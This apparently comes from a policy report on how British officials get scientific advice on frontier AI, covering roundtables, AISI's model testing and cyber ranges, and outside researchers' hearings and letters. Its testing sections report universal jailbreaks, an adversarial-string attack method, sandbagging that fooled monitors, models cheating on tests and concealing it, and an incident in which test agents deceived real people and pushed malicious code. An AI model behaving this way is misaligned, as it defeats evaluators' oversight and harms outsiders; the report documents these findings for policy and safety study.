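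The guests did not all agree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently suggested that companies and countries might coordinate a slowdown. Huang had criticised calls to slow down, and he told the meeting that each company should hold back its own product until it was safe enough. The Korea Times reported his speech, but the discussions that followed were confidential. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from both sides of the Atlantic, ran them for the next few weeks with companies, government and academics.

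The result was the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Ditchley published on 4 December as the King hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace. Two of them are that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always stay in control, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The guests included Andy Burnham, Ollie Ilott, the official in charge of the AI Taskforce, and Sir Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* lists more of them.

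Nvidia and Anthropic were both represented at the launch, which was possible partly because the principles are so general. They call for "prudence at the frontier", in the words of IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which supporters and opponents of a coordinated slowdown can endorse equally easily. They do not prescribe any regulation. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to work out who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, how to test it and how to step in when something goes wrong. The companies could disagree about all of these harder questions.

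### The missing roundtables of 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public record of McLean, AISI or the AI Taskforce holding a roundtable with outside scientists on frontier AI risk in 2025 or 2026, though they may have done so privately. GO-Science used workshops to write the scenarios it published in June 2026, but the workshops were not meant to advise ministers on a particular decision.

Several other meetings come close to being roundtables with scientists on frontier risks. Professor Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the culture department, spoke at a conference of officials and academics, but its subject was using AI well, according to CDDO's *Turning research into action at the AI in Government and Academia Summit* (2025). In December 2025 the national AI institutes met in San Diego to compare their evaluation methods, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on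 AI measurement and evaluations*. In June 2026 Narayan created a board of ten open-source developers under the age of 30 and planned roundtables with them during the year. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) describes the board as their direct line into government. There is no record of an equivalent board of scientists who study frontier risks.

Before he warned MPs on 30 November, Burnham relied on AISI and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and 10 Downing Street mentioned no meeting with scientists outside government. A few independent scientists might have questioned both AISI and the companies, although two conversations are quicker to arrange than a roundtable, and AISI could check some of what the companies told him.

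| Event | Question | Scientists and companies | Record | Dissent on record | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing Street, 2023 | Risks, Britain's role and growth | 16 of 17 guests from companies, none from universities | Press release with names and topics | No | None known |
| Royal Society, 25 October 2023 | AI risks across the sciences | Senior scientists from universities and industry, and 40 students; shares unknown | Short accounts, and a later note on the student test | No | Meta promised to use the students' findings |
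| 24 pre-summit events, 2023 | AI's risks and benefits | Hundreds of people; shares unknown | Joint summary without names | Yes, but without numbers | Possibly the call for an evidence review |
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | Four risks and four kinds of response | Mixed, with governments and civil society; shares unknown | Chairs' summaries | In a few places | A promised list of research questions |
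| Bletchley, 2 November 2023 | Priorities and next steps | Shares unknown | Chairs' summaries | Very little | Nominations to an expert panel |
| Dumfries House, 17 September 2026 | Principles for AI | Company leaders prominent; full list unknown | Speeches; later talks confidential | Huang's speech | Ten principles |
| Buckingham Palace, 4 December 2026 | Launch of the principles | Company leaders, ministers, officials and a few scientists | Principles and speeches | No | Too early to tell |

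### Are roundtables a good way to get advice?

Roundtables are fast and reach many people. The government published the first Bletchley summaries on the day of the discussions, while GO-Science took far longer to release its full report on the 2023 scenarios. Hundreds of people took part in the pre-summit events, many more than GO-Science consulted for its 2023 paper. Roundtables also help people trust each other. This is hard to measure but could matter a great deal in an emergency, when officials have only hours to find the right scientist and persuade a company to share what it knows.

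The evidence on candour is mixed. The Chatham House Rule probably made it easier to discuss a pause at Bletchley, because a company's employee could support one without being named in the press. But the host still hears who says what. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers under the Rule. Participants at all three supported the AI rules of the Bank's own regulatory arm, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). They may well have meant it, but a bank would find it hard to criticise its supervisor's rules in person.

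Scientists can also be reluctant to contradict officials at a roundtable. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a Royal Society workshop where Neff sat with the AI minister and Dame Ottoline Leyser, who then ran Britain's main public research funder. A young researcher hoping for a grant might hesitate to disagree with either of them. Neff herself did not seem shy, and the next day she was on the BBC saying what she thought the summit should cover. Deference is likely to be a bigger problem for people with less secure jobs, who are often the ones testing the models every day.

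The host's control over the guest list is harder to excuse. Rebecca Finlay, who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI and chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables, complained after the June 2026 G7 summit that heads of state and technology executives had seats at the table while everyone else looked on. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she argued that governments should rely on science that people can publish, debate and revise. A closed meeting makes this difficult, because a critic cannot challenge a claim without knowing who made it or on what evidence.

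### Knowledge that stays with one person

Even a well-chosen group can fail to use what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They wrote 16 facts about each of three imaginary candidates for student president, and asked groups of four university students to choose the best candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. All three had four bad points, and the other facts were neutral.

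In some groups every student read all the facts, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the others, Stasser and Titus divided the facts up so that each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and most began by preferring B or C. The four students together still had every fact, and could have discovered that A was best by telling each other what they had read. But only 24% of these groups chose A when the facts made the members lean towards the same rival, and 12% when the facts split them between B and C.

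Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all four know it, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If only one knows it, the chance is still 30%. At a table of twenty, a fact that everybody knows is almost certain to come up (1 − 0.7²⁰ is about 99.9%), but a fact that only one person knows still has a 30% chance. Later experiments mostly agree with the first. Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them.

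This could easily happen with frontier AI. Suppose a biologist knows that one laboratory step is the main obstacle to making a certain virus, a company engineer knows that an unreleased model has become good at explaining that step, and a security official knows that somebody has been attempting it. Each fact alone gives little reason to worry. If the three spend the meeting discussing published test results, which they have all read, they may all leave reassured. Unlike the students, the engineer and the official may also be under orders to keep quiet.

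Stasser and Titus's students were not experts, however, and they had to agree on a choice. Most roundtables do not vote, so a scientist with an unusual piece of information does not need to convince the others, as long as one official writes it down.

The best defence of roundtables is that they are meant to find questions, which later testing and research can answer. By this standard the pre-summit events did fairly well, because officials were willing to include a point that only one person had raised and did not pretend that everyone agreed. But a question known to only one participant is easy to miss, for the same reason that a fact known to only one participant is. The defence also does not apply to a meeting that produces a statement of principles, or to a minister who says that "experts agree" because nobody at the table objected.

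### Better roundtables

The easiest improvement would be to ask each participant, a few days before the meeting, to write down what they know that the others probably do not. The chair could then start with those points. Stasser and his colleagues found in later experiments that groups brought out more of this knowledge when everyone knew in advance who was expert in what. Written answers would also help a junior researcher disagree with a famous one. Formal methods such as Delphi go further by having experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds.

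The summary could also be much more informative without breaking the Chatham House Rule. The Bank of England distinguished between what "most" and "several" participants thought, and noted where views were mixed. A chair could go further and report, for example, that four of the twelve university scientists and none of the six company representatives supported a pause, and give each side's reasons. The host could also publish the guest list if everyone agreed beforehand.

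Standing groups show that publishing a record need not take long. The government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which advises on AI in public services, met on 3 June 2026, and a summary was online within two weeks (GDS (2026)). The Council for Science and Technology, which McLean co-chairs, publishes its members' names and its minutes. Its *Meeting minutes, December 2025* (2026) also include what became of earlier advice, such as recommendations on obesity that the government was putting into practice. A roundtable's host could report what became of the participants' advice after six months, so that they would know whether attending had been worthwhile.

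Officials could also spend part of the meeting on a test in which the scientists predict what a model will do, try it, and then discuss why they were wrong. This would not suit every question, and some tests are too dangerous or take weeks. But in 2023, 40 students learned something definite about Llama 2 in less than two hours.

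## What can government scientists learn by testing models themselves?

Government scientists who test frontier models can learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, sometimes before its release. Their tests cannot show that a model is harmless, and the results go out of date within months. In Britain, AISI does this testing and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It cannot force companies to hand over models, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched one without letting AISI test it first.

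### From a model to a minister

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and a New York Times article in The Indian Express describe most of AISI's process, which has roughly seven stages:

1. A company agrees to let AISI test a model, often before release. AISI uses the model over a connection to the company, which may switch off some safety filters for the purpose but does not explain how it trained the model.
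2. AISI chooses a risk. The main ones are cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, and effects on people such as political persuasion. It also tests safeguards.
3. It sets tasks that bear on the risk, and measures how well human experts do them or estimates how long they would take.
4. It runs the model on each task, usually ten times.
5. It tells the developer what it found, so that the company can fix problems.
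6. It briefs the rest of government, including the national security agencies.
7. It sometimes publishes. In its first two years AISI shared results mainly within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Comparing a model's score with human scores makes it useful to a minister. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with relevant PhDs scored 38%. By 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. Without the human score, a minister might think 61% was a mediocre mark.

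AISI averages a model's success rate over all the tasks in a set. It estimates the uncertainty in that average, called the standard error, by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model averages 50% on 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3 ÷ √25 = 0.06. The true average then probably lies between about 38% and 62%, so another model that scored 55% might be no better.

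Some of AISI's experiments measure what people can do with a model's help. In one, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. Odds are the number of successes for each failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The margin of error ran from 2.8 to 7.9, or 41% to 66% in this example. Ministers need to know how much a model would help someone do harm, and an experiment like this comes closer to measuring that, although carrying out a plan in a laboratory is harder than writing one.

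### What two years of tests found

AISI did not name individual models when it published these results, because it wanted to show the general trend.

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% worse (2022) | 60% better |
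| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

An apprentice here is someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could finish at least one of its expert-level tasks, which usually need at least ten years' experience.

The self-replication result sounds the most alarming, but it also requires the most careful interpretation. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power. The models did better on the early steps than the later ones, and AISI thought they would probably fail in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

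In every system they tested, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to answer many kinds of request that its developer trained it to refuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and AISI found much weaker protection against other kinds of misuse. In a separate comparison, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so ministers cannot assume that smarter models will be safer. Safeguards improved mainly where companies had put effort into them.

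### Mythos and Zero Energy

AISI's best-known test is probably its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published six days after the announcement, reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier.

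Each of those exercises tests one skill, while a real attack needs many skills in sequence, so AISI had built a cyber range, or simulated computer network, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

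AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ministers acted without waiting for an answer. On 15 April they cited the test in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told business leaders that the threat was changing and that their response had to change with it.

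*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, some of the improvement could be luck, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

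AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck can't explain much of this, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20.

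Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one. It also lists the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had automatic protection but no people defending it, and Zero Energy did not include the cloud services that most real organisations rely on. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in.

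The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, took account of these limits and still gave firm advice. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably breach any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He told organisations to repair weaknesses within hours instead of days. To move from evidence to advice, Haigh combined AISI's result with the NCSC's own knowledge of how well real companies protect themselves.

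### How fast the evidence ages

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, but officials may use it a year later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *m* months old is too low by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d*. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete in about half of attempts was doubling roughly every 8 months. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which makes the factor 2^(12/3.6), or about 10.

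| Doubling time | Tasks | Six months old | One year old | 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, 2025) | Cyber | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | Cyber | 2.4 | 5.9 | 14 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | Mostly software | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

The rates of 8 and 3.6 months come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show that progress has become more than twice as fast. However, AISI's own estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

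Suppose an official read in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2026 that models could complete cyber tasks of just over an hour. That figure dates from mid-2025, about 18 months earlier. At the slower of AISI's growth rates, the figure would now be about 5 hours, and at the faster rate about 14, so an official who planned for one hour would be badly wrong in either case. Both estimates assume that the trend has continued, which only new tests can confirm.

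The tests also become outdated. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI's trend suggests, it would have doubled while AISI was building Zero Energy. Once every new model passes a test, officials can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. AISI could build tests at several levels of difficulty at once, but the hardest would probably look like a waste of money until a model passed it.

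Old results are still useful for predicting what anyone will soon be able to download. People can run open-weight models on their own computers and easily remove the safeguards. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh therefore expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Testing a closed model can give ministers a few months' warning if AISI gets the model early.

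### Staff, money and access

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, including former intelligence officers and weapons inspectors, according to The Indian Express. The British government had backed it with £360 million (about $480 million). That sum appears to cover several years, since AISI's annual budget is only about eight times the $10 million budget of its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

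Below its most senior level, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. It has hired good people, but some see the job as a temporary "tour of duty", so a government that relies on them will have to keep replacing them.

American companies choose to let Britain test their models, partly because skilled attackers can then find faults before criminals do. Britain's spending has not given it a right to this access. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Anthropic's Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

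American policy was already making this access less certain. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department fully lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

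On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model. This suggests that AISI was not singled out, but the institute still could not test what the model could do. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, even though that was also restricted to selected American organisations.

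Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That concern is reasonable for a model that can break into computer networks. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and any delay leaves Britain less time to protect them.

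The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. AISI's December result shows that it does have OpenAI's recent models. Narayan also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

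Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it there. A company could respond by launching late in Britain or not at all, and the law would not cover a model used only in the company's American offices. AISI's voluntary access has worked better than one might expect, but it is least reliable when the American government has its own reasons to keep a model in the United States.

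### Does a failed test mean a model is safe?

A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing is not necessarily safe, because its score can depend on the testers. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so criminals with more money or patience might get further.

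In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and showed little of what it could do with the rest, so AISI warned against concluding that power stations were safe for the moment. A newer version of the model finished the simulation in May.

AISI replies that it is still useful to know the minimum a model can do. If a model can take over a weakly defended network, companies with weak defences should improve them, and it doesn't matter much whether the model could do more. This argument works well for warnings, but a minister who wants to know whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit on its abilities, which AISI cannot supply.

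### Models that notice the test

A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. Testers worry especially about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to look less capable. AISI found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitoring. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that had sandbagged without being told to. In a few cases, however, a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

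This result is moderately reassuring about the models of 2025. However, the search could detect an intention to underperform only if the model wrote it down in its reasoning. AISI expects sandbagging to become harder to detect as models do more work with fewer written steps.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026 AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five had cheated, and most did not disclose it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Testers who look only at the final score could overestimate one model and underestimate another. The best protection is to read the records of what a model did, but a single run can last for many hours, and AISI already needs AI to help search the records.

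### Secrecy

People who test unreleased products usually sign non-disclosure agreements, and AISI keeps much of its research private. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions. Most academics cannot test unreleased models and so cannot repeat AISI's experiments on them.

AISI has good reasons for this secrecy. Published instructions for defeating a model's safeguards would help criminals, and companies would be much less likely to lend AISI their models if it revealed commercial secrets. AISI can also warn ministers directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their November letter to the Prime Minister. But secrecy about weapons does not explain why Parliament has struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to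 answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### Errors in AISI's own tests

Testing models for dangerous abilities can be risky. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human reviewer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

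AISI accepted much of the blame. In some runs, mistakes in its instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had no system for watching them as they worked. AISI, which tells ministers how fast models are improving, had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

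AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier. It published what had happened, paused its riskiest cyber tests and planned an outside review with METR. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

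AISI also learned from the incident that the agents had deceived people without being told to, and that some misbehaved even when they had correct instructions. An ordinary score would not have shown this. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the internet switched off, so the models could not reach outsiders. The set-up error in that test was much less serious, but it made the task easier than AISI intended. AISI will correct the error in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

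## What can researchers outside government contribute, and what limits them?

Researchers outside government contribute experiments, public criticism and warnings that officials and company employees may not feel free to give. They are limited mainly because AI companies hold most of the evidence. A single paper or hearing has rarely changed policy. The outsiders who got the most attention in 2026 did so by writing open letters, testifying to politicians or resigning.

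### Ways to reach a minister

Researchers outside government can test AI systems and publish the results without being asked. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used a computer to search for strings of apparent nonsense that would make language models answer harmful requests. They ran the search on models that anyone could download, and reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose inner workings they could not see. They warned the companies before publishing. The companies could block those particular strings, but the underlying weakness remained, and AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

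AISI also pays outsiders to do research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with grants of up to £1 million and free cloud computing for some teams. Anthropic and Amazon are among the backers, so the researchers, though independent of government, are not entirely independent of company money. There appears to be no public record of a minister changing a policy because of one of these projects, which is unsurprising for research that takes years.

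Secondments and advisory posts have had a clearer effect. Yarin Gal came from Oxford to direct research at the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and the team he helped to build became AISI. Advisers can also continue to speak in public. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, both signed an open letter criticising AI companies in October 2026, according to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026).

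Select committees are open to almost any expert, but they are slow and cannot make law. In January 2023 Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor and co-founder of an AI company, told MPs that competition was pushing technology firms to drop safeguards, and he called for regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom*. In 2024 the committee concluded that the next government must be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Britain still relied on voluntary co-operation almost four years after Osborne spoke.

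Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached much the same conclusion faster. The academics Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy testified to it in December 2025 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Nine months later, the committee called for an AI Bill and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

### The hearing of 13 October 2026

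Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called four AI companies to an urgent hearing on safety in October 2026. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that he told them recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers had shown that British policy was not yet fit for the future. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers as witnesses in the first hour, the companies in the second and officials in the third.

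The researchers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. None was listed as representing a university, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) described all four as former employees turned whistleblowers. They told MPs that commercial pressure, contracts and the fear of losing money discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such agreements and let him keep the shares.

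Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI defended the company's record by saying it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company believed its released models were safe.

Cancelling a model is expensive, so Duff Gordon's example is evidence that OpenAI acts on some of its own tests. But it is weak evidence of how managers respond when staff object to an experiment. According to elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA*, OpenAI employees had warned managers about dangerous behaviour by its agents weeks before the Hugging Face hack, and managers let the experiments continue so as not to delay commercial plans. MPs could not settle the matter by listening to both sides, because only OpenAI has the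 full record of who warned whom.

The companies also disagreed. Booth-Smith wanted binding rules, and Duff Gordon wanted at least some, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding legal framework when asked directly, and said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular industries.

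MPs also asked what would happen if MI5 or AISI brought evidence that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith said that their companies could stop or withdraw the model, but that they do not always control a model another firm is hosting, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. This was useful because a minister might otherwise assume that a developer can switch its model off everywhere.

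Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. In their later report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. They want a regulator separate from AISI that could pause risky training and require independent checks of companies' safety claims. They also want protected channels for whistleblowers, a proposal supported by the former employees' evidence. These changes would require the government to adopt the Bill.

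### The scientists' letter

On the day of the hearing, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyber-attacks. They were responding to the Hugging Face hack and to similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their three recommendations, which in brief are:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should contain them much more securely, and should start by disconnecting them from outside networks, which is called air-gapping.
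2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to agree on safe ways of giving models more access, such as an internet connection. It would also keep a register of containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents caused by a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The first recommendation is practical for at least some tests, since AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection. Air-gapping is less suitable for a model designed to work online, so the scientists also wanted standards for wider access.

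The letter's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ron Rivest of MIT also signed. Rivest co-invented RSA encryption, and his signature matters because containing a hostile program is largely a computer security problem. David Lie, a signatory at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

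Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He does not appear to have said why, but CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* noted that he blames the incidents mainly on engineering failures. In an interview published before the letter, he said that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what they were told and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were full of holes. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reported that he called such incidents totally preventable.

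The scientists partly agreed with LeCun. They described the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But they also wanted more research on making models behave predictably, because a better sandbox does not remove a model's tendency to try to escape. LeCun worries more that dominant companies will shape regulation to keep smaller competitors out. An official who saw only that he had not signed could easily miss that he also thinks the companies' test environments were badly built.

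Seven weeks after the letter, Andy Burnham said he wanted an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks (Lynch and Corbett, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). The scientists had asked for something similar. They may have influenced him, but OpenAI had also told MPs that incident reporting should be compulsory, and Canada's AI minister had raised the idea of an international board with other G7 ministers in September. The letter probably added to support that was already growing.

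### The employees' petition and a resignation

Employees of AI companies had published a petition of their own, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they were not asking for a slowdown yet. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this distinction let people sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. He counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, including Dario Amodei's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition.

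President Trump then raised the possibility of further controls on AI development, according to Semafor. The petition came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so it is hard to know which prompted him. By late September he was calling fears about AI "sick conspiracies", although the companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House that month.

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, replied in support, putting the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham faced questions in Parliament that day about the dangers of AI and acknowledged risks to national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Byrne's mention of whistleblowers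 later that month suggests Coxon also helped bring about the October hearing.

Coxon told New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He gave up a job at one of the leading AI companies to say this, which is good evidence that he meant it but weaker evidence that he is right. Neither he nor Hubinger showed how they had reached their estimates.

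### What does a signature count tell a minister?

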